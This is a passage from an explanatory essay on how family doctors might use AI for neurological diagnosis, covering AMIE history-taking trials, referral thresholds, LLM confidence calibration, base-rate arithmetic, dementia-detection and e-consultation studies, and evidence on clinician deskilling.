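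A more modest proposal is to give the clinician and the software the tasks each does better. Everett and colleagues cite work in which researchers measured which cases of breast cancer in lymph nodes pathologists tend to miss, then trained software to be strongest on those cases. Doing the same for neurology would require good records of family doctors' mistakes, and such records are scarce.

The results for PULSE suggest another division, in which the AI lists the possible diseases and the clinician ranks them. Across the 82 cases, PULSE named 270 different diseases and the one senior specialist named 209. The specialist ranked the right disease first more often, in 65.9% of cases, though the difference could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues found that PULSE sometimes chose a rarer or more elaborate explanation without good evidence for it, or wrongly suggested cancer.

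Ranking diagnoses is hard for people with little experience. Working without AI, one junior specialist, 26 months into the job, included the right disease among four possibilities in 63.4% of cases but put it first in only 14.6%. A family doctor is no better placed to decide which of five polyneuropathies fits her patient, but she can collect findings, which a text-based AI cannot. The AI could name the diseases and the signs that would distinguish them, the doctor could look for those signs, and the AI could then revise its list. This only works if she can elicit the signs, which may be the skill she lacked in the first place.

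### An AI that takes the history

Google has tested this kind of division with the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an LLM system designed to interview patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that may ask questions but must not give the patient a diagnosis or a plan. A second program checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. When AMIE has enough information, it writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan and drafts a message to the patient. A family doctor later reads the note alongside the full conversation, edits it, and either approves the message or asks to see the patient.

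The researchers tested this on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for two groups of clinicians working under the same rules. After the doctor's review, the leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3% for early-career doctors and 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to interview by text without giving their opinions, which is not how they normally work. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates them.

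The doctor's review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but the reviewers' edits did not improve the diagnostic list in 93.3% of AMIE's cases and made it worse in 21.7%. Many of the lists were already right and could not be improved. Still, independent doctors endorsed the reviewer's decision in only half of the cases, and in most cases they thought the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

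The section of the note for examination findings and test results was often empty. That matters little in many illnesses, but the woman's absent ankle reflexes should be recorded there. A doctor who approved the note from a desk would be approving a diagnosis for a numb foot that nobody had examined.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 real patients who chatted with a later version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. A doctor watched each conversation by video and never had to stop one, but stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. In this study AMIE did tell patients which diagnoses were possible. Their doctors, most of whom later examined them in person or by video, received only the conversation, a summary and the same list of possible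 diagnoses.

Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. It was among the first three in 75% and first in 56%. Independent doctors rated AMIE's diagnostic lists about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper.

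The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved anyone's diagnosis. The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own, and just over half of the final diagnoses were not based on a diagnostic test. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's conversation or summary before the visit. The arrangement depends on clinicians reading this material beforehand, and those with ten-minute appointments may skip it more often.

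One small result does favour an unhurried interview. Two patients had to leave the study because the chat revealed that they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their chart, one a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern.

AMIE has not had a comparable test in neurology, where many patients would find it hard to use. The Boston study required a computer and English as the patient's main language. Someone with a severe tremor may be unable to type, someone whose stroke has affected their language may be unable to answer, and someone with dementia may answer fluently but wrongly. Summaries can also introduce mistakes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found that documentation improved but had factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36%.

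### Which arrangement suits a clinician who does not know the disease

Making a diagnosis first and then showing it to the AI suits a doctor who knows the disease and wants criticism of her reasoning. It is the worst option for a doctor who doesn't know the disease, because her diagnosis is probably wrong and the AI may well repeat it.

Independent opinions are easy for her to get, since she only has to leave her diagnosis out of the request. They suit her if her findings are sound and she can settle a disagreement, for example by repeating the examination, ordering a test or asking a neurologist. Cardiologists surveyed by Mahdavi (2026) said they would respond in much the same way to an AI that contradicted them, with more tests, another look at the data or a second opinion. The participants in the heart sound experiment could only replay the recording, which may be partly why so many gave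 in.

Reading the AI's list first is reasonable if the patient is still there and the doctor treats the list as things to check. But she will have few findings at that stage. TechTarget reports a study by Mass General Brigham researchers, published in April 2026, in which LLMs named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive information, but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Other studies have found LLMs much better at differential diagnosis, so how the answers were marked may explain part of that figure. Even so, she should ask the AI again after the examination rather than rely on the early list.

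An assistant that runs throughout the consultation suits a doctor who doesn't know what to ask or which signs to look for, if she can carry out the examination it suggests.

AI history-taking suits slow problems, such as five months of numbness, in patients who can describe them, if the doctor reads the summary and then examines the patient. It does not suit sudden weakness, because a patient who waits days for an appointment could miss the chance of treatment.

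The woman's doctor could combine several of these. The AI would take the history before the visit, and the doctor would read it, examine both legs, and record what she found and which parts of the examination she left out. The doctor would then write down her own diagnosis, give the AI the findings but not her diagnosis, and compare the two answers before the woman left. None of the trials described here tested that sequence.

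## When a case should go to a neurologist

Suppose the woman's doctor goes through that sequence and finds both ankle reflexes missing. The AI now ranks polyneuropathy first and lists diabetes as the most likely cause, with chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy further down. The doctor could order blood tests, treat whatever they show and see the patient again in three months. Or she could refer the patient to a neurologist, which may mean a wait of weeks or months. Researchers call the second choice deferral, which means that a clinician or a tool passes the case to someone better placed to decide it.

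### Weighing a mistake against a wait

The doctor should refer when the expected harm of deciding now exceeds the cost of waiting for the neurologist. The expected harm is the chance that her diagnosis is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong diagnosis would do. Neurologists make mistakes too, so the rule has to count only the errors that a referral would prevent. She should refer if:

(her chance of error − the neurologist's chance of error) × harm of an error > cost of waiting

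In an invented example, missing a case of the treatable nerve disease does 100 points of harm. The wait does 10 points, which covers the patient's worry, any further nerve damage and the appointment that another patient doesn't get. If the neurologist would be wrong 10% of the time, the doctor should refer once her own chance of error is above 20%. If the wait did 20 points of harm, she should refer only above 30%. In a country with one neurologist for every few million people, waiting may do so much harm that she should nearly always decide for herself.

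Nobody can really measure these harms in points. The rule is still useful because it shows that an uncertain doctor should refer only if the neurologist is likely to do better and the difference would matter to the patient. The doctor can also reduce the harm from waiting by ordering the blood sugar and vitamin B12 tests on the day she refers.

Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer". *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes it from abstention, in which a model withholds its answer. A model that defers also needs an estimate of how well the person receiving the case will handle it. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the problem to several experts who differ in accuracy and cost. A family doctor similarly chooses between a general neurologist, a subspecialist with a longer wait and the emergency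 department.

### What should make the doctor doubt her diagnosis

Some symptoms, known as red flags, are reason enough to send a patient to hospital the same day, and no estimate is needed. Numbness around the genitals with trouble passing urine can mean that a disc is crushing the nerves at the bottom of the spine. Weakness that climbs from the legs over a few days can reach the breathing muscles, and a headache that becomes severe within a minute can be caused by a bleed. A mistake or an ordinary wait would be disastrous in these cases, so the patient should go even if an AI tool diagnoses something harmless with high confidence.

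A disease that does not follow its expected course is a less obvious warning sign. Pain from a slipped disc usually eases within weeks or a few months, so numbness that is still spreading after five months is a reason to doubt that diagnosis. A doctor will notice this more reliably if she writes down at the first visit what she expects to happen and by when.

An error is also more likely when the doctor and the tool disagree, especially if she has repeated the examination and still can't say why the tool is wrong. An error is less likely when they agree, but the reduction is much smaller if both relied on the same note.

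An error of ten percentage points in the tool's stated confidence can reverse the decision on whether to refer, even though this looks the easiest of these signals to use because it is already a number. If the AI gives a diagnosis with 85% confidence and that figure is accurate, the chance of error is 15%, which is below the 20% threshold in the example, so the doctor can go ahead. But if the AI is right in only 75% of the cases in which it gives 85%, the chance of error is 25% and she should refer.

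### Is 80% confidence right 80% of the time?

A tool is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers usually group the tool's answers by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error. It treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

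In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each of six LLMs 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
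| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

The best two models did fairly well, and newer models may do better. But Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and noticeably worse calibrated, so a doctor can't assume that an accurate model's confidence is reliable. The subject mattered even more than the model. Averaged across the six models, the calibration error was 4.1 points for questions about skin disease and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. So a single figure for all of medicine is a poor guide to how far a neurologist or family doctor can trust a model's confidence about a nerve disease.

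Larger models are not reliably better calibrated. GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions, but *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about medical images, found worse calibration in the larger model in seven of 15 comparisons. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probabilities a model computes for each possible answer tend to be more reliable than the confidence expressed in its written answer. A doctor using an ordinary chatbot does not see these probabilities.

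#### When the right answer is missing

Unlike a multiple-choice exam question, a family doctor's list of suspected diseases may not include the right answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five LLMs on 500 questions, then replaced the right answer to each with "insufficient information" and tested them again. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, with 82.8% accuracy and an average confidence of 80.9%. On the altered questions, it chose "insufficient information" only 19.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

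The test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained all their information. A model that reached the right answer but was not offered it might reasonably pick the closest option. GPT-5's confidence also fell, to an average of 69.1%, and this was more useful than its choice of answer. If a clinic had referred every case in which GPT-5's confidence was below 80%, it would have caught about 77% of the wrong answers. The same rule would have caught only about 31% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, because GPT-4o's confidence stayed high.

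Under such a rule, the clinic would probably also have referred many cases that GPT-5 had right, because GPT-5's average confidence on the ordinary questions was only just above 80%. Boie and colleagues point out that making any cut-off stricter lets through fewer confident mistakes but holds back more correct answers. Where neurologists are scarce, each unnecessary referral makes another patient wait longer.

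Tahermazandarani and colleagues also warned the models that clinical details might be missing. The warnings hardly changed the models' confidence, which the researchers count as a failure. But the questions weren't missing any details, and accuracy did not fall, so there was no reason for GPT-5's confidence to drop.

#### Alzheimer's disease or depression

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested the calibration of a small, older model, GPT-4.1-nano, on a problem that neurologists see often. Depression can impair memory and concentration enough to resemble early Alzheimer's disease. Nazzal wrote 45 short cases in which the evidence pointed strongly, moderately or not at all to one of the two conditions, and gave the model each case in three wordings.

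The model was right 93.5% of the time when the evidence favoured one diagnosis. In all 27 trials where the evidence was evenly balanced, it answered that more information was needed. When the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease but some of it pointed to depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%.

Those nine trials are only three cases, each worded three ways, and a better model might well get them right. Still, they show how a good average can hide poor results on the kind of case where a doctor would want help. A family doctor hardly needs help with an obvious case of Alzheimer's disease. She is more likely to consult the AI about a patient who is both forgetful and sad.

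Developers can train models to be better calibrated. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), a new training method reduced the share of answers that were both wrong and highly confident from 17.4% to 3.1%. The test used only 50 cases, each run five times.

### Can the AI decide when to refer?

A tool could decide when a case needs a neurologist and tell the doctor to refer the patient. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three LLMs the same 50 invented cases at four stages, with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the information. At each stage, the model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case over to a clinician.

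At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the available information, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in 50%, although none was left. If clinics left the referral decision to the software, a patient's chance of seeing a neurologist would depend heavily on which product the clinic had bought. The models' settings were not quite equal, because the researchers switched off extended reasoning for GPT-5.6 Terra but did not set it either way for the other two.

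Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two options, making a diagnosis or abstaining. Having all three options instead reduced its wrong diagnoses only from 32 to 30, which could be due to chance, and reduced its correct ones from 105 to 78. Qwen also did not clearly benefit from choosing its own questions. It made a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of cases after receiving the piece of information it had requested, and in 38.1% after receiving one chosen at random.

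The study has no reference standard for when a model should have handed over a case, so it can't show which model had the best policy for doing so. Other work suggests that the more common fault is answering too readily. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors and LLMs marked answers to clinical questions and could decline if they weren't sure. Doctors declined more often as the questions got harder, but the two LLMs whose marks were closest to the doctors' never declined. *CLEAR* (2026) gave models a choice between one wrong answer and asking for help. On average, they asked for help 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

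For now, a clinic would do better to set its own referral rule and use the AI's confidence as one input.

### The same result in two clinics

The same confidence in a tool's result can be right in one clinic and badly wrong in another, because the base rate of the disease differs. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where half have a neurological disease, and 1,000 in general practice, where 2% do, using a hypothetical tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

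| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 450 | 18 |
| False positive results | 50 | 98 |
| Correct negative results | 450 | 882 |
| False negative results | 50 | 2 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 15.5% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.8% |

The last two rows show the tool's predictive values. In general practice, 116 patients get a positive result but only 18 of them have the disease, because 98 of the 980 healthy patients also test positive. The same arithmetic applies to a scan reader such as Prima. If the tool's developers had set its confidence using patients from the specialist clinic, it would show 90% confidence in a positive result in general practice, where only 15.5% of positive results are correct.

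A negative result is more useful to the family doctor, since only two of the 884 patients who test negative have the disease. That is largely because 98% of her patients don't have it, but a negative result still lowers the risk from 20 in 1,000 to about two in 1,000. That is often low enough to stop looking, unless the patient has a red flag.

A positive result raises the risk from 2% to 15.5%, which is a reason to do another test rather than to tell the patient she has the disease. If a second test with the same accuracy were also positive, the risk would rise to about 62%, provided the two tests did not tend to make the same mistakes. A general clinician can therefore use such a tool mainly to rule the disease out and choose whom to test further.

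The example uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both clinics. This favors the tool, because patients in general practice often have earlier and milder disease, which is harder to detect.

### A message in the inbox

The Indianapolis dementia trial tested whether clinicians act on such a result. In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nine clinics in low-income neighbourhoods to three groups of three. The 5,325 patients in the trial were 65 or older and had no diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The first group of clinics continued usual care. In the second, an algorithm searched patients' health records for signs of early dementia and sent a message to the clinician's inbox if the risk was high. The third used the same algorithm and also invited patients to answer ten online questions about their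 memory, mood and daily life.

| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| Had tests or other assessments | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| New diagnosis within a year | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |

The algorithm alone did not raise the number of diagnoses, and its slightly lower figure could be due to chance. The odds of a new diagnosis were 31% higher with the algorithm and questionnaire together than in usual care, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 64%.

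The questionnaire's own results can't account for most of the extra diagnoses. Only 20.7% of the patients invited filled it in, and according to the published counts, clinicians diagnosed 15.9% of those who never completed it, compared with 13.7% of those who did.

Boustani and colleagues suggest that having the questionnaire made clinicians trust the algorithm more. It may also have reminded staff to think about dementia in all their patients. Or the three clinics may have differed from the others, although the researchers found little variation between clinics. Since no clinic used the questionnaire without the algorithm, the trial can't show that the algorithm was needed.

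A flag alone might change nothing for several reasons. The algorithm flagged 36% of the patients who hadn't completed the questionnaire, and a clinician who gets the same warning about one older patient in three will probably pay less attention to it. The patient may have come about her knee and never mentioned her memory, so the clinician has to raise the subject of dementia based only on a score. That conversation is much easier to start if the patient has said in a questionnaire that she gets lost on the way home. The messages recommended referral to a specialist memory clinic, so a lack of instructions was not the problem. But staff made little use of the system at first, and the researchers had to repeat the training and change the display.

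Patients' own complaints may matter more than the kind of warning. Boustani and colleagues cite a trial in the Bronx among people with existing cognitive complaints, in which a brief memory test more than tripled the odds of further dementia care, such as tests or a referral. An earlier Indiana trial offered brief tests to older patients in general and recorded new diagnoses in 3.4% of patients with testing and 3.1% without.

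Another approach is to rely less on inbox messages. *Increasing Dementia Detection in Health Care Systems* (Dublin, Barnes and Ling, 2024) describes a trial called eRADAR, in which the health system invites the patients its algorithm flags to a "brain health" visit in primary care, so clinicians don't have to find time for the subject in a visit about something else.

More diagnoses are also not necessarily better ones. The Indianapolis trial counted diagnoses in the patients' records without checking whether they were right.

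### A better test without AI

A Swedish study is a useful comparison because it gave doctors the result of a new blood test for amyloid and tau rather than advice from AI. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) gives interim results for 1,310 patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, 383 of them in primary care. Dementia specialists also assessed the primary care patients independently. The reference diagnosis combined clinical assessment with a spinal fluid test or an amyloid PET scan.

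Before seeing the blood result, the primary care doctors were right about Alzheimer's disease in 65% of their patients, and the specialists were right in 76% of the same patients. After seeing it, the primary care doctors were right in 93% and the specialists in 94%. The starting figures are believable because Lund University reported similar ones in an earlier study of blood testing, 61% for primary care doctors and 73% for specialists.

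With the blood test, the primary care doctors nearly closed the gap with specialists without learning more neurology, which suggests that they had mainly lacked information. No AI tool described so far has brought general clinicians level with specialists on real patients. But the blood test answers a narrow question, and it was likely to agree with the reference diagnosis because both depend on measuring amyloid. A patient can also have amyloid in the brain while something else causes most of her symptoms.

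Although the primary care doctors were accurate, a positive result made them no readier to diagnose Alzheimer's disease on the spot, and they preferred to have a specialist confirm it. Specialists' readiness to diagnose it immediately rose from 1.9% to 55.4%. After a negative result, the share of cases in which primary care doctors were ready to decide at once rose from 12.9% to 25.0%. They used the test mostly to rule the disease out, which is consistent with the arithmetic for general practice, though these patients already had symptoms and the base rate among them was much higher than 2%.

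Sebastian Palmqvist, the neurologist who led the study, considers this caution appropriate. It also fits the rule for deferral. Wrongly telling patients that they have Alzheimer's disease does serious harm, waiting a few more weeks usually makes little difference in a disease that develops over years, and someone has to judge whether drugs that remove amyloid are safe for each patient. But if primary care doctors refer every patient with a positive result, the test will shorten the queue for specialists only by the number of patients it rules out.

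### Asking a neurologist by message

A family doctor who wants advice can consult an AI, make a full referral, or request an e-consultation. In an e-consultation, she sends a neurologist a written question with the patient's findings and gets a written answer, usually without the patient having to travel. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* studied such a service in the Netherlands, including 744 questions to neurologists. The family doctors said whether they would have referred the patient without the service, and the researchers checked what happened over the next six months.

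| | Patient referred | Patient not referred |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would have referred | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Doctor would not have referred | 12.4% | 18.8% |

The doctors said they would have referred 68.8% of these patients without the service, but only 44.1% went to a neurology clinic. If they were right about what they would have done, the service avoided about one appointment for every four questions.

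The 12.4% were 92 patients who would otherwise have stayed with their family doctor. They made up about 40% of the patients whom the doctors had not planned to refer. Some presumably had a disease that the doctor hadn't recognised, a problem that AI tools are also supposed to solve. But the doctors had asked about these patients, so they must have had some doubt. Neither an e-consultation nor a chatbot helps a patient whose doctor sees nothing to ask about. The figures also count referrals rather than correct diagnoses, so some of the 37.1% may have needed an appointment they didn't get.

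Results vary widely between services. *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care*, a systematic review covering many specialties, found 57 studies, in which the share of patients who avoided a referral ranged from 18% to 97.5%. Many of these studies did not record how many patients the doctors would have referred without the service. In one that compared referrals before and after the service began, the share of patients not referred rose from 14% to 39%, a change about as large as the Dutch one.

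The service also depends on doctors using it. *Implementation of a stroke/TIA e-consult increases outpatient stroke Teleneurology consults* describes a programme for American veterans with a stroke or a brief warning stroke (TIA), in which only 61 of 1,680 requests were for written advice. Most of the requests to the programme's own neurologists were for a video appointment, which at least lets the neurologist see the patient walk and speak.

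An AI is faster and cheaper than either, and it is available at night. But a neurologist can take over the case if the written answer isn't enough, and knows how long the local queue is and which patients can safely wait. The AI could also help the family doctor prepare her question, for example by suggesting that she test both ankles before sending it.

Remote advice also lowers the threshold for deferral, because the penalty for waiting is smaller. If the penalty for a written answer is two points instead of ten, and the neurologist is still wrong 10% of the time, the family doctor in the invented example should ask whenever her own chance of error is above 12%, rather than 20%. The 10% error rate is probably too low, because the neurologist has only the doctor's note to go on unless she writes back to ask, for example, how the doctor tested the reflexes.

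## What regular AI use does to clinicians' own skill

Referring a patient to a neurologist makes sense only if the neurologist is less likely to be wrong than the family doctor using AI. Today's neurologists mostly built that advantage over years of diagnosing patients without AI. Regular use of AI could improve their skill, weaken it, or keep the next generation from acquiring it. Very few studies have measured any of these effects.

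### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the woman's family doctor uses an LLM for a year and, after a dozen reminders to test both ankles, learns to do so unprompted. A neurologist who lets software read every EEG may lose her own skill at reading them, which researchers call deskilling. A trainee who has had the same software since his first day may never acquire that skill. Turney, Young and colleagues, in *AI Use for Medical Students*, call this last effect "upskilling inhibition".

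A neurologist and a trainee may both produce excellent reports while using AI. Any difference in their own skill shows only when they work without it, so a study has to test them that way, on new cases. To show that clinicians have lost skill, it also needs to measure how well they did before they started using AI, and how similar clinicians who never used it did over the same period. To show learning or upskilling inhibition, it needs a comparison group that trained without AI. The same trial can reveal either effect, depending on which group does better. If possible, the test should take place weeks after training, since people forget much of what they knew right after a lesson.

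Asking clinicians how their skill has changed is no substitute for testing it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in ten countries and found substantial concern about losing skills, but most of them worked where AI was still rare, and the survey did not test their performance.

### Better answers with the tool in hand

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 German medical students three written cases of rheumatic disease. Students who could use ChatGPT-4o as well as books and websites put the right disease first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who had only books and websites. The trial did not test the students without ChatGPT afterwards, so it does not show whether using it improved their own diagnostic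 skill.

In one of the cases, some students may have learned something false. The patient was a woman of 20 with rheumatoid arthritis. In the ChatGPT group, 73.5% of students made the correct diagnosis before consulting ChatGPT, but only 52.9% did afterwards. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. Two students asked it about the age limit and so kept their correct diagnosis. *From promise to practice* (Shahrizaila and Brinkmann, 2026), a review of AI in clinical neurophysiology, uses the word "mis-skilling" for trainees learning an AI's errors as fact.

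Before the students used ChatGPT, the more confident ones were more often right, but afterwards their confidence had no clear relation to their accuracy. Doctors depend on that relation to decide when to refer a patient.

AI can greatly improve people's performance while they use it but leave them with almost no added skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials mostly outside medicine, describes a trial in which 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions. Those with an AI assistant performed 1.67 standard deviations better during the sessions. On a test without AI straight afterwards, they scored 61.3% and the others scored 62.9%.

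### What students could do without it

Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how fourth-year medical students in China made a diagnosis after losing access to AI. Their preprint had not been peer reviewed, and the figures here come from Bihorac. One AI gave students answers on request. Another gave no answers and asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both, the students diagnosed one difficult case on their own.

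| Students' AI support at the start | Solved the case a week after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Questions about their reasoning, no answers | 24.6% |
| Answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

Most teachers would predict the order of the first two rows. The last row is more surprising because the students who had struggled through the hard cases alone did worst. There is therefore no sign here that AI keeps students from learning, even when it gives them the answers.

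These results need considerable caution. The analysis included only 389 of the 496 students who had entered the trial. If weaker students were more likely to give up when an AI kept questioning them, the students left in that group would look better even if the questioning hadn't helped. Because the results rest on a single case, students who got it right may have reasoned better or may just have known the disease. Even in the best group, three quarters of the students got the diagnosis wrong.

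In *Tool and Tutor?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues used more cases but tested students sooner. They taught 336 second-year medical students in China to judge whether a nodule on a lung scan was cancer. All the students heard the same lecture and then watched a 25-minute lesson on ten patients. For half the students, the lesson's scans showed an AI's markings and its estimate of cancer risk. The students then judged 30 new scans, half of them showing cancer, with or without the AI.

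Scores depended on whether each answer was right and how confident the student was, and totals could range from −300 to 300. Among students who took the test without AI, those who had trained on the marked scans scored about 22 points higher. This is evidence of learning, but a human expert had explained every marking, so the AI supported the teaching more than it provided it. Having the AI during the test raised scores more, by about 60 points for students who had trained without it.

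The students who had learned from marked scans also missed more cancers when they worked alone. They raised fewer false alarms, which improved their total score, but a missed cancer is much worse for a patient than a false alarm. The students may have learned, in part, to say "cancer" less often.

He and colleagues could see this only because half of the scans were benign. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students worked with different kinds of AI support and later judged 30 cases without it. The right answer to all 30 was "positive", so a student could score well either by learning to spot the hidden sign or by becoming more inclined to answer "positive".

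The evidence that AI helps students remember facts is more encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, 99 medical students each studied both with AI and in the traditional way. A month later, they scored 61.4% of their original marks on what they had studied with AI and 35.9% on what they had studied traditionally. Such knowledge is useful, but a family doctor who knows that chemotherapy can damage nerves may still not think of it when a patient complains about her foot.

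Turney and colleagues searched the literature in October 2025 and found only four studies of these effects in medical students, with a total of 408 students. AI generally helped with basic knowledge. For complex reasoning, one study found no overall difference, and others suggested that students using AI did worse.

### Endoscopists on the days without AI

Whether experienced doctors lose skills is a separate question, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

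In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In about the three months after it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the software off. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

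The study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. One important change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of examination times to help check this.

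With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had slipped, so AI looked helpful mainly because it was being compared with that weaker performance. A change in the patients would produce the same pattern, because fewer adenomas would lower the figures with the software on as well as off.

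Chance may also explain why the decline was steepest in the two centres that started with the highest rates, since an unusually high rate over three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But all four centres declined, so this can't be the whole explanation. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A doctor who has examined bowels for 27 years is unlikely to forget how in three months. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, their performance might recover within days of removing the software for good, without the retraining that lost skill would need. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell whether they had lost attention or skill.

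Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible for the Polish study's results. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes its results as a reassuring signal about the same kind of software. For now, the Polish study justifies running a proper trial but is weak evidence of what will happen to neurologists.

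### The skills of a neurologist in training

A search found no comparable trial in neurology training. The available evidence consists of neurology teachers' opinions and some indication of which skills software is already taking over.

Reading EEGs is probably the skill most at risk. Software can mark the complete recording before a neurologist looks at it, and Shahrizaila and Brinkmann list several such products that American regulators have cleared. One sorts whole recordings into normal and abnormal, then classifies any abnormality it finds. Trainees learn to read EEGs by looking at many of them, including some with harmless waves that resemble epileptic discharges. If the software has already marked the suspicious places, trainees get much less practice at searching the rest of the recording. If it marks a harmless wave as epileptic and nobody corrects it, a trainee may repeat that mistake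 for years, and patients may take drugs they don't need.

Clinicians' skill in nerve conduction studies is at less risk for now. The examiner has to decide which nerve to test next and notice when poor technique causes a poor result. According to Shahrizaila and Brinkmann, software that interprets the results is not yet reliable enough for widespread use.

The skill of localising the lesion is also at risk, though less obviously, because an LLM can go from a description of the symptoms to a list of diseases without the doctor ever working out where the damage is. Scans offered a similar shortcut before AI. In *AI in clinical diagnostics*, Khan (2025) recalls struggling to localise a patient's problem as a trainee neurologist and suggesting that they see what the scans showed. His supervisor pointed out that the clues were already in front of him. His teachers had warned that scans would erode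 bedside skills. AI therefore adds to an old problem, though Khan's evidence that it has made the problem worse comes from his own observations, not measurements.

The physical examination is the hardest part to automate, since software can't tap the woman's ankle, but it could still suffer from neglect. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual account of how skills fade: people who hand over a task lose the chance to repeat it, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. If a scan or a list of diseases always settles the diagnosis, nobody finds out that a trainee holds the reflex hammer badly. But a tool that prompts for the reflexes on both sides could make doctors examine patients more often.

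How much a lost skill matters depends on who loses it. A family doctor loses little by relying on a tool for a disease as rare as myasthenia gravis, as long as the tool is available and usually right. It matters more if she stops taking a careful history, which she needs for every patient. It matters much more if a neurologist can no longer recognise myasthenia without help, because other doctors send her the cases they can't diagnose even with their tools.

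### Supervising a tool without depending on it

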